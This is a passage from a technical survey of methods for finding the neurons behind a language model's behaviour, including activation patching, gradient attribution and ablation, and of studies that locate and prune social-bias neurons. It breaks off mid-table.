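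Bias is a particular difficulty because it is itself an association between related things. A neuron might be active on hospital work and, more weakly, on female names. The essay's standard would count it as clean, with one main job and a related offshoot, but the offshoot is the problem for someone checking a recruitment tool. The small share of unexplained poles also becomes important if that person wants to certify that no such neuron is left. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles, and the unexplained 2 to 4 per cent comes to roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

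Someone trying to change a stored fact may meet the same obstacle. Huang and colleagues could not change the answer through any single neuron on some tasks, including naming a country's capital. Even if every neuron involved is recognisably about the fact, a researcher who finds one of them may believe the search is over when most of the fact is stored elsewhere.

The sparsity that Tigges and colleagues measured does not justify pruning nine neurons in ten, because the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations belong to different neurons on different inputs.

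## How to find the neurons behind a behaviour

Researchers who want to change a behaviour usually start from the behaviour rather than from descriptions of neurons. They score every neuron, then intervene on the highest-scoring ones to see whether the behaviour changes. Dai and colleagues used this method to look for "knowledge neurons" that store facts, and *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) lists later uses for bias, languages and cultures. Studies differ mostly in how they compute the score.

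### Comparing activations and training probes

The cheapest score needs only texts with two labels, such as sentences about men and sentences about women. A researcher runs the model on all of them, averages each neuron's activation over each group, and ranks the neurons by the gap between the averages:

$$\text{score}_j = |\bar a_j^{A} - \bar a_j^{B}|$$

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) proposed this ranking. It takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per text. Contrast pairs make the comparison cleaner.

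The score measures what a neuron responds to but not what it writes, so a neuron whose output vector is almost zero can still rank first. Taking the absolute value also discards which group raises the activation, which is a problem when the result is used as an unsigned bias score. Averaging can miss a gated neuron entirely. If its activation is +5 on half of group A, −5 on the other half and 0 throughout group B, both averages are zero and so is the score.

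A probe is a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. A linear probe learns a weight $w_j$ for each neuron, computes $\sum_j w_j a_j + b$, and chooses a label from the sign of the result. Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of these weights in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). This method needs labelled texts and one round of training. Unlike a comparison of averages, the probe uses all the neurons together, but this makes single weights harder to interpret. If two neurons duplicate each other, the probe can give all the weight to one and none to the other.

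Researchers often defend a ranking by showing that a probe restricted to the top 50 neurons still predicts the label well. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this result depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. They studied multilingual BERT, counting the 768 entries of a layer's output as neurons (the looser sense of the word). Across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, they gave two kinds of probe the same rankings, including random and reversed ones. In almost half of the combinations, good rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, as they should. In the rest, one kind of probe could do better with a random or reversed ranking than the other kind did with its own best ranking. This was partly because one kind tended to memorise which words had which label.

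### Gradient attribution

Gradient methods take the model's output into account. The researcher first picks a number $F$ that captures the behaviour, such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The gradient of $F$ with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which $F$ changes when that activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates what the neuron adds compared with an activation of zero. With a contrast pair, attribution patching multiplies it by the difference between the two activations instead:

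$$\text{score}_j = (a_j^{\text{other}} - a_j)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}$$

A neuron therefore scores highly only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the output is sensitive to that difference. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that activates strongly on "keys" and weakly on "key". It scores highly for subject-verb agreement only if the difference affects the choice of verb. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component at once, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

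The gradient-based score takes little compute because it treats the model as a straight line around the current activation, but this approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose a neuron adds 3 units to $F$ for each unit of activation up to 1, and nothing more after that. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although setting the neuron to zero would lower $F$ by 3.

Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $a'$ (zero, or the activations on the other input) to the actual activations $a$:

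$$\text{IG}_j = (a_j - a'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 3 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 1.5, and 1.5 × 2 gives the correct answer of 3. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over several steps and compute a gradient at each step.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used eight steps to check a ranking from RelP, the newer attribution method that Arora and colleagues used. The two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons in a small model called Pythia, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both lists. However, the candidates for that circuit came from RelP, so the agreement can't show whether both methods missed any neurons.

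A better check is to compare the scores with neurons found by another method. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* did this for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B. The top 40 neurons by activation times gradient included between 61 and 93 per cent of the neurons that an earlier study had identified for addition. That is good enough for a shortlist, but the method can miss more than a third of the neurons. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also warns that gradients can be an unreliable approximation of causal effects.

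### Activation patching

Activation patching, which Huang and colleagues used to test GPT-4's descriptions, replaces the estimate with an experiment. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), an interpretability tool for non-experts, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shifts the answer towards "Paris", that activation carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

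The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that pairing a prompt about the Colosseum with one about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Pairing the English prompt with its Italian translation would locate the parts that deal with language, and pairing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would locate the parts that deal with the choice of attribute. The experiment misses neurons that do the same thing on both prompts, even if the behaviour depends on them.

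The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether it is sufficient to produce "Paris", while copying the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the original was necessary. If either of two neurons can produce the answer alone, only the sufficiency test finds them, because removing one leaves the other to produce it. If the answer needs both, only the necessity test finds them, because restoring one is not enough.

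Zhang and colleagues call causal methods such as patching the gold standard for locating a behaviour, but patching needs one forward pass per neuron. At a hundred passes a second, patching all 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 77 minutes for one pair of prompts at one token, and sixteen days for 300 pairs. Researchers therefore usually use gradients to shortlist neurons and patch only those.

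Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the result as a difference between scores, because probabilities distort the size of an effect. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates, adding 2 to the difference (the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome") raises the probability of "Paris" by 46 percentage points when the difference starts at −1, but by less than 2 points when it starts at −6. The score difference can also mislead, because the Colosseum run strongly favours "Rome". A patch that only damages the model will bring the two scores closer together, which can look like progress towards "Paris".

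### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation to test how the model behaves without that neuron, and the result depends on the replacement value. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over many texts, and resampled ablation copies the value from another input. With a contrast pair, resampled ablation is the same as activation patching.

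In an invented example, a neuron's activation is 5 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, 1 on the Colosseum prompt and 4 on average over ordinary text. Each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the gap between "Paris" and "Rome".

| Ablation | New activation | Fall in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 4 | 0.5 |
| Resampled from the Colosseum prompt | 1 | 2.0 |

The neuron can appear to be a major or a minor cause of the answer, depending on which value replaces its activation. Mean ablation measures only the effect of the difference between the neuron's activation on this prompt and its average on typical text, and resampling measures the effect of the difference from its activation on the Colosseum prompt. Zero ablation also removes what the neuron adds on almost every input, which has nothing to do with Paris. Later layers may never have received a value near zero from this neuron during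 training, so some of the damage can come from the value being unusual.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured how much the effect of ablation depends on the values that replace the originals. They ablated a random half of the units in the attention layers of the language model Mistral 7B. The model's top guess for the next token was right 60 per cent of the time before ablation, 50 per cent after mean ablation and 48 per cent after zero ablation. With values copied from random inputs, accuracy fell to between 18 and 27 per cent. Two papers can therefore ablate the same units and report very different damage if they use different replacement values. The experiment doesn't show that resampling is a bad method, because it did not test MLP neurons, and random characters or tokens are a much cruder source of values than a matched prompt.

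### Why shares do not add up

Take another invented example. On "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model scores "Paris" 6.0 above "Rome". A researcher ablates neuron A and the gap falls to 4.5, so A's share of the effect is

$$\frac{6.0 - 4.5}{6.0} = 0.25$$

or 25 per cent. The odds of "Paris" over "Rome" fall from about 400 to 1 to about 90 to 1, so the model still gives the right answer. It is tempting to conclude that four such neurons would explain the whole gap. That would hold if neurons contributed independently, but the same result for A fits two quite different arrangements with another neuron, B:

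| Ablated | Gap if B is a backup for A | Gap if a later neuron needs both A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| A | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 4.5 |

In the backup case, A contributes 5.0, but B makes up for 3.5 of that when A is missing. A's individual share is therefore only 25 per cent and B's is 0, while the pair's share is 83 per cent. In the other case, A and B have an effect only through a later neuron that is active only when both are. Ablating either one removes the whole effect, so each has a share of 25 per cent. These add up to 50 per cent, but the pair's share is only 25 per cent.

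Backup of this kind occurs in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that take over when another head stops working, and cite a study in which the compensation was about 70 per cent, the figure used for B here. The six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" show a related kind of redundancy. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* tested them on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", where the model gave its top word an average probability of 0.57. Ablating all six changed that probability by 0.42 on average, but ablating any one alone barely changed it. The paper calls this "redundant voting".

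For more diffuse behaviours, the effect of a single neuron may be too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated neurons in a small reasoning model and measured the loss on the reasoning it wrote out. Ablating one neuron typically changed the loss by about a quarter of the smallest change the experiment could detect. When Mishra ranked the neurons separately on two halves of the data, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100.

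Mishra also found that, in 90 per cent of groups of 100 neurons, ablating the whole group had an effect opposite in sign to the sum of the neurons' individual effects, and concluded that neurons' effects cancel out. Rounding error may explain some of this, because each sum adds up a hundred numbers too small to measure reliably. Either way, a ranking of individual neurons for such a behaviour is mostly noise.

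### How a search can pick the wrong neurons

A neuron can contain information that the model doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov tested for this by changing the top-ranked neurons and checking which word multilingual BERT then predicted. A successful change would turn "makes" into "made", keeping the same verb but changing its tense. The kind of probe that tended to be most accurate produced the worst rankings on this test in most cases, and a simple comparison of averages produced the best. For Spanish grammatical number in the last layer, the ranking from the comparison of averages changed 40 per cent of words as intended, against 16 per cent for that probe's ranking.

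These results required extreme activations. Setting units to zero didn't work, because about 400 of the 768 units in an early layer could be zeroed without changing the output. Antverg and Belinkov instead shifted each unit from its average for one label towards its average for the other, moving the top-ranked unit by eight times the distance between the two averages. Smaller shifts made fewer of the intended word changes, and larger ones did more unrelated damage. Such an experiment shows that the model can respond to a unit, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that unit at normal values.

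Without a comparison with random neurons, general damage to a model can be mistaken for evidence that the neurons behind a behaviour have been found. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) looked for hate-speech neurons in GPT-2 Large using 2,000 hateful comments. They switched off the top ten neurons and tested the model on ten sentences from the same 2,000. The average probability of each sentence's true last token fell to about 5 in a million, which they take as evidence that the neurons represent hate speech. But GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform guess would give the right one a probability of 20 in a million, and a model that does worse than that has probably stopped working altogether. They compared their neurons with those chosen by other scoring methods, but not with ten random ones, and for hate speech they didn't report the effect on harmless text.

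Testing on the data used for selection would be a problem even without such damage. Suppose no neuron in Llama 3.1 8B affected a behaviour and the scores were pure noise. The top 100 of 459,000 neurons would still score about 3.8 standard deviations above the average, because the researcher picked the highest scores. On new data their advantage would disappear. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* avoided this problem by finding groups of neurons on ten million prompts and testing them on another ten million. Even groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3 per cent of the new prompts.

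An average can also hide neurons that behave inconsistently across inputs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, score a neuron by how much it contributes to the update that its own layer makes. If $v_j$ is the output vector and $\hat d$ is the direction of the layer's whole update, scaled to length 1, then for each token

$$e_j = a_j\,(v_j \cdot \hat d)$$

Wang and colleagues then rank neurons by the lower end of the uncertainty range for the average of $e_j$, which is a cautious estimate of that average. Suppose one neuron has values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 on four tokens, and another has 4, 0, 0 and 0, so both average 1.0. Without a correction for small samples, the lower end is about 0.9 for the steady neuron and below zero for the erratic one, so RACE scores the erratic neuron as zero.

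This protects against small samples better than against inconsistency. If the erratic pattern continued for a thousand tokens, the range around the average would narrow so much that its lower end would also reach about 0.9. The results fit this, since RACE and a plain average of the same values performed almost alike. Wang and colleagues used one set of programming problems to select five MLP neurons per layer in Qwen3-4B, then set those neurons to zero. Accuracy on that set fell from 82 to 74 per cent with RACE and to 75 per cent with the plain average. On a second set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 84 per cent to zero with both methods.

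A model that falls to zero on one programming test but scores 74 per cent on another seems more likely to have changed how it writes its answers than to have lost the ability to program. Wang and colleagues ablated the top 1 per cent of MLP neurons in each layer, after excluding those that also scored highly on Wikipedia text, and scores on the two tests fell to 3 and 1 per cent. Accuracy fell from 94 to 85 per cent on one mathematics benchmark and did not fall on a general-knowledge benchmark. Excluding neurons that matter for ordinary text is a stricter control than comparing with random neurons, most of which do very little.

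### A checklist for published claims

A reader who meets a claim such as "these neurons carry the bias" can ask:

- Does "neuron" mean a hidden unit in an MLP layer, and at which tokens did the researchers score it?
- Did they change the neurons and measure the output, or only show that a probe can read the attribute?
- What replaced the ablated activations, and does the effect survive another choice?
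- Did they test on data that played no part in the selection, preferably from a different source?
- How much does the same number of random neurons from the same layers change, and how much do neurons that matter for ordinary text change?
- What happened to unrelated tasks?
- Did they ablate the whole group together, or add up the effects of single neurons?
- Is the effect similar across most inputs, or does a large effect on a few of them produce the average?

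## Finding and removing social bias

Studies of bias neurons often fail to separate three results that need different evidence. Detecting a bias means showing that a model's output, or the activation of some of its neurons, differs between social groups. Explaining it means showing which parts of the model cause the difference in output. Removing it means changing those parts so that the difference shrinks on prompts that weren't used to choose the parts, while the model keeps its other abilities.

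A researcher can get one of these results without the others. A neuron may activate differently for "man" and "woman" only because the model needs the distinction to choose the right pronoun later. An edit can reduce a measured bias without helping to explain it, for example by damaging the model so badly that its answers become random.

### How researchers measure bias

CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of sentences about nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, religion, age and disability. Each pair has a stereotyped sentence, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things", and the same sentence about another group, in this case men. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference (*The BIAS Detection Framework*, 2024). The size of the difference in probability doesn't affect the score.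 Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, report 56.7 for GPT-2 Small and 65.5 for Llama-3 8B.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question-Answering, uses multiple-choice questions. Each one has a short context about two people from different groups, a question, and three answers: one person, the other person, or "unknown". The context might mention a grandfather and a grandson booking a taxi on a phone, and the question might ask which of them struggled with the app. In the ambiguous version the context doesn't settle this, so "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated version supplies the missing fact. For ambiguous questions, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, use the benchmark's original score:

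$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left[2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1\right]$$

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions and chooses "unknown" 40 times, the stereotyped person 45 times and the other person 15 times. Its score is 0.6 × (2 × 45/60 − 1), or 0.3. The formula simplifies to stereotyped answers minus anti-stereotyped answers, divided by the number of questions, or (45 − 15)/100 in this example.

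Other researchers measure a gap between decisions. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct what price a buyer should offer a seller. The prompts were identical except for the seller's name, for example Hunter Becker or Jamal Washington. They ran each prompt 100 times and computed the standardised mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar X_{\text{Black}} - \bar X_{\text{white}}}{s_p}$$

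The numerator is the gap between the average prices for Black-associated and white-associated names, and $s_p$ is the typical spread of prices within a group. If $s_p$ is 1,000 dollars for a car, an SMD of −0.59 means that the model's suggested offers are on average 590 dollars lower for sellers with Black-associated names.

A model that answered at random would look perfectly fair on all three measures, scoring about 50 on CrowS-Pairs and about zero on the other two. A fall in measured bias therefore means little without a test of what else the edit changed.

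### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues (2020) began this line of work with *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They borrowed a method from causal inference that estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate factor. Here the treatment is a change to the prompt, and the intermediate factor is a neuron or an attention head.

Take the prompt "The nurse said that", and suppose GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 0.40 and "he" 0.10. The ratio of the anti-stereotyped pronoun to the stereotyped one is 0.25. The researcher then keeps the prompt but uses activation patching to give one neuron the activation it has on "The man said that". If "he" rises to 0.14 and "she" falls to 0.35, the ratio becomes 0.40. The neuron's indirect effect is

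$$\frac{0.40}{0.25} - 1 = 0.6$$

An indirect effect of zero means that changing the neuron alone makes no difference. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives the general formula, which averages the indirect effect over many prompts.

Vig and colleagues traced gender bias in GPT-2 to a small subset of neurons and attention heads, according to *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025). This causal evidence goes further than showing that some neurons react to gendered words, but it doesn't show that those neurons could be removed safely. A neuron that passes on a person's gender would have a large indirect effect whether that gender came from a stereotype about nurses or from the word "man". Ablating it could make the model less likely to assume that a nurse is female, but also less likely to write "he" about a man.

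### Fairness Pruning

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, tried a method that takes less computation, needs no gradients or training, and runs on consumer hardware. They wrote 70 English contrast pairs, using five templates for each of 14 pairs of attributes, such as old and young or Christian and Muslim. The attributes cover age, gender, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, and religion. The prompts stop mid-sentence, as in "A [man/woman] approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed". Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens.

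They ran the model on both prompts and recorded every neuron's activation. For neuron $j$ and a category with a set $P$ of prompt pairs, the score is

$$\text{BiasScore}_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left|\,\bar a^{(1)}_{j,p} - \bar a^{(2)}_{j,p}\right|$$

where $\bar a^{(1)}_{j,p}$ and $\bar a^{(2)}_{j,p}$ are the neuron's average activations over the tokens of the two prompts. Because the formula takes the absolute value before averaging over pairs, a neuron that reacts to "Muslim" with +1 in half of the pairs and −1 in the other half scores as highly as a consistent one.

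They then took the neurons with the highest scores in one category, between 1 and 40 of them, and set all of their weights to zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 131,072 neurons, that is at most 0.031 per cent of the total. Finally they ran BBQ again. These are the bias scores on its religion questions, in per cent, after they removed the neurons with the highest scores for religion:

| Model | Neurons removed | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions |
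|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the smaller model, removing five neurons lowered bias on ambiguous questions but raised it on the others, and removing 40 raised it on both. In the larger model, removing 20 neurons lowered both bias scores, one of them below zero, which indicates a preference for anti-stereotyped answers. The text that the models wrote also became less biased in some cases and more biased in others. After five neurons for race were removed, Llama-3.2-1B no longer wrote that a police officer threatened to shoot a Black man, and wrote instead that the officer searched him. But after the same removal, it wrote that the neighbours of a Latino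 family "started to hate them", which the intact model had not done.

Some of this change may be noise. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so a score of 5.33 per cent means 32 more stereotyped answers than anti-stereotyped ones, and 3.67 per cent means 22 more. Five answers switching from the stereotyped person to the other would account for the whole change. A model that chose between the two people at random would typically score about 4 points away from zero. Llama-3.2-1B also has little bias to remove by this measure. Across all the ambiguous questions, it names the stereotyped person about 51 per cent of the time when it names anyone. The change in the larger model, from 36 extra stereotyped answers to 9, is harder to attribute to noise. But the experiments include no run with 20 random neurons from the same layers, so it is unclear how many answers would have changed anyway.

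### Why an unsigned score moves bias both ways

Martra and colleagues blame the score, which measures how strongly a neuron reacts to a group but not whether its reaction strengthens the stereotype. An invented example shows the problem. A model completes "The [man/woman] works at the hospital as a", and the measure of bias is the score of "nurse" minus the score of "doctor" when the prompt contains "woman". Two neurons react to the word:

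| Neuron | Activation on "man" | Activation on "woman" | BiasScore | Effect on the gap per unit of activation | Contribution on "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Suppose the rest of the model contributes 1.5, so the gap is 1.5 + 1 − 1, or 1.5. Removing A lowers it to 0.5. Removing B raises it to 2.5, because B was counteracting the stereotype. Removing both leaves it at 1.5, and someone who saw only that result might conclude that neither neuron affected bias. BiasScore ranks A and B equally, so the top 5 neurons and the top 40 both contain a mix of the two kinds, and the net effect of removing them depends on which kind dominates.

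To remedy this, Martra and colleagues propose prompt pairs in which the researcher knows beforehand which prompt produces the biased answer, so that the score can keep its sign. Keeping the sign would not by itself separate A from B, since both are more active on "woman". The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, so the researcher needs the sign of its effect on the output, which requires the last column of the table.

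The neuron with the highest BiasScore for religion in Llama-3.2-1B scored 32 per cent above the next one. Yet removing it alone barely changed the BBQ results, and the model produced exactly the same text for five of nine test prompts. Martra and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron regulates bias within a redundant system that compensates for its loss. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the neuron reacts strongly to religious words but has little influence on the answer. Removing it together with the neurons thought to compensate for it would help to distinguish the two explanations.

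### Scoring neurons by the answer they promote

Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, avoided the problem of sign by starting from a specific stereotyped answer. They extracted 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs as triples, such as "young people, lack, work ethic". GPT-4o mini turned each triple into ten fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "[MASK] are often accused of lacking work ethic". They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron in several BERT models raised the probability of the stereotyped group. Neurons that lower this probability get negative scores and are left out of the ranking. On average, they found between 1.3 and 2.5 neurons per stereotype.

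They then switched off the selected neurons for each category of bias, about 13 to 18 at a time, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the right word less well. When perplexity doubles, the word's probability has typically halved. In one BERT model, perplexity rose to 1.93 times its earlier value on stereotyped sentences and 1.30 times on control sentences. In another, bert-base-uncased, the figures were 2.34 and 2.03, so the right words kept about 43 per cent of their former probability in stereotyped sentences and about 49 per cent in control sentences, a small difference.

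The controls were also stereotypes, from other categories of bias, so the comparison shows some selectivity between stereotypes but doesn't measure the effect on ordinary text. Voria and colleagues tested general ability separately on software-engineering tasks, such as spotting rude comments, and report a mild and often negligible loss. A rise in perplexity also doesn't show which word replaced the stereotyped one. The model might now rate old people as equally likely to lack a work ethic, or it might predict a nonsensical word.

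Gamboa and colleagues brought signed attribution to newer models that follow instructions. They asked the model to fill the blank in sentences from CrowS-Pairs and applied integrated gradients to the probability of the stereotyped answer ("Women") minus the probability of the other answer ("Men"). Then they set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and tested the model on BBQ, a different dataset with a different format, in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They also measured accuracy on about 1,800 general-knowledge questions in the same languages:

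| Model | BBQ bias score before | BBQ bias score after | Accuracy before (per cent) | Accuracy after (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0 | 39.5 |

The baseline scores describe each model's strongest stereotypes, which is partly why they are far higher than those of Martra and colleagues. Bias fell by between 22 and 85 per cent in the three models on a benchmark that was not used in the selection, which is better evidence of removal than most studies offer. But Llama, which lost the most bias, also lost the most accuracy. The accuracy questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and Llama lost over a third of its margin above that. Some of its improvement on BBQ could come from its answers becoming more random.

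Gamboa and colleagues compared this with a score based only on activation, which picks neurons that are active mostly on stereotyped sentences and seldom on Wikipedia text. Removing those neurons lowered bias by 20 per cent in Llama, 5 per cent in Olmo and 1 per cent in Gemma. Gamboa and colleagues acknowledge that the stereotyped sentences, which crowdworkers wrote, differ from Wikipedia in style as well as in prejudice, so some of these neurons may respond to informal writing.

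### One general bias component or many local ones

If a model had one component for racial bias, pruning it in one situation would remove the bias everywhere. Ma and colleagues tested this with the gap in suggested prices. They scored units by activation times weight, separately for prompts with Black-associated and white-associated names, and pruned those in the top 40 per cent for Black names but outside the top 35 per cent for white names. They use "neuron" loosely, for units in attention layers as well as MLP layers.

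They tested every pruned model on the same ten purchase prompts, such as advice on buying a particular product, and varied where the pruned units came from:

| Source of the pruned units | Average SMD after pruning neurons | Average SMD after pruning attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Units common to the other nine purchase prompts | −0.20 | −0.31 |
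| Units common to prompts about services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning neurons almost eliminated the gap when the researchers chose the neurons using the same prompt they tested, which is the easiest possible test. Pruning neurons chosen using other purchases removed about two thirds of the gap, and pruning those chosen using other kinds of decision removed about 37 per cent. In every condition, at least 98 per cent of the answers were still plausible prices, but this is a narrow check of what the model can do, since it could still give sensible prices after losing the ability to do arithmetic.

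Ma and colleagues conclude that no universal "bias neuron" exists, and that racial bias is partly a general concept in the model and partly specific to the context. The purchase prompts and the other prompts shared only 12 to 16 per cent of their pruned units. Some of that overlap is chance, because each set contains at least 5 per cent of all units, and two unrelated sets of that size would be expected to overlap by at least 5 per cent. The sets are also too large for the bias to be attributed to a few neurons, since 5 per cent of the MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B is about 23,000.

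To find units that work across contexts, Ma and colleagues kept only the units that appeared in every set, so the cross-context edit also pruned the fewest units. Some of the lost effect may come from this smaller number and not from the change of context. Pruning the same number of units in each condition would show whether it does. If the context does matter, a developer can't remove a bias once for every user of a model, and Ma and colleagues argue that the law should therefore also hold responsible the companies that deploy a model for a specific purpose.

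Other studies also find that the parts of a model involved in bias change with the situation. Gamboa and colleagues compared the top 500 neurons for each language. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, English and Chinese shared 30.6 per cent of them, and Chinese and Filipino shared 12 per cent. Both figures are far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance, but most of the neurons still differ. The overlap between kinds of bias was greater, reaching 81 per cent for one pair in Gemma.

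Chandna and colleagues found much less overlap between kinds of bias in GPT-2 and Llama-2, but they studied edges instead of neurons. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. They scored edges by attribution patching, comparing prompts such as "Afghan people are so" with versions in which another word replaced the nationality. The edges that mattered most for nationality bias hardly overlapped with those that mattered most for gender bias. Changing the nationality prompt to "As expected, Afghan people are so" also produced a largely different set of edges, but the sets for gender stayed similar across two sentence types.

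The important edges also changed when Chandna and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with nationality, although the models' bias stayed the same. Prama and colleagues repeated this in October 2026 with "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue a sentence about "we" more positively than one about "they". They built 660 prompts from 165 identities and four sentence forms, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and added up the probabilities of positive words and negative words among the most likely next tokens. After training on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92 per cent of its 300 most important edges for "we" prompts, but Llama-2 7B kept 2 per cent.

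They also trained the models to reduce this bias. GPT-2 Small then kept 98 per cent of its important edges, while Llama-3 8B kept none of its important edges for "we" prompts. So whether the list of important edges changes is poor evidence of whether a bias has changed. A developer who updates a model would have to search for the important edges again. The edges in both studies connect components larger than neurons, so the results apply to individual neurons only by analogy.

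### Whether bias and ability are separable

Martra and colleagues state that demographic bias and general ability run on separable circuits, because Llama-3.2-1B retained 99.49 per cent of its performance after they zeroed the neurons. That figure is an average over five benchmarks and four edits, which removed 5 or 20 neurons. They didn't measure general ability after the 40-neuron edit. Zeroing 20 of 131,072 neurons would probably do little harm whichever neurons they were, so high retention is weak evidence of a separate circuit for bias. The percentages also understate the loss for a small model that scores close to guessing. The worst result was a drop of 0.77 points on a science test where the intact model scored 37.2 per cent and guessing would score 25. The model kept 98 per cent of its score but lost 6 per cent of its margin over guessing.

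More importantly, the same edits didn't reliably reduce bias. An edit shows that bias and ability are separable only if it removes a substantial bias and leaves the ability intact, and none of these edits did both on every bias measure.

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, provide the clearest case of shared neurons. Llama-7B ranks "woman" far above "man" as the next word after "The nurse is a", and "man" above "woman" after "The guard is a". Some of the neurons that mattered for these rankings were what Yu and Ananiadou call gender neurons. One in layer 20 has an output vector that promotes "herself" and "mother" and suppresses "himself" and "son". Its activation was 1.09 on the nurse sentence and −0.03 on the guard sentence.

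Other neurons that ranked among the top ten for gender bias had no visible connection with gender. They are in the first layers and activate on the special token that marks the start of every text. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed two of these "general neurons", accuracy fell from 63.5 to 31.5 per cent on a reading test and from 51.9 to 7.5 per cent on arithmetic. The model's answer to "3+5=" changed from 8 to 1. Yu and Ananiadou traced this error to later neurons whose activations depend on the early ones. The activation of one that promotes "eight" fell from 3.79 to 0.48. A search for bias neurons that only measures how much each neuron matters to a biased sentence will therefore also pick neurons that matter to every sentence.

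Their own method tries to screen these out. It shortlists 150 neurons by their contribution to gendered predictions, drops those that act at the start token, and then ablates the rest one at a time to measure the effect on both gender bias and arithmetic. It edits the best 50. They chose the neurons on their own collection of 500 common words and tested on other datasets. These are the results for Llama-7B, including two simpler ways to choose 50 neurons and ordinary fine-tuning on sentences with reversed stereotypes:

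| Test | Original | Screened neurons | Largest activations | Earlier ranking without screening | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
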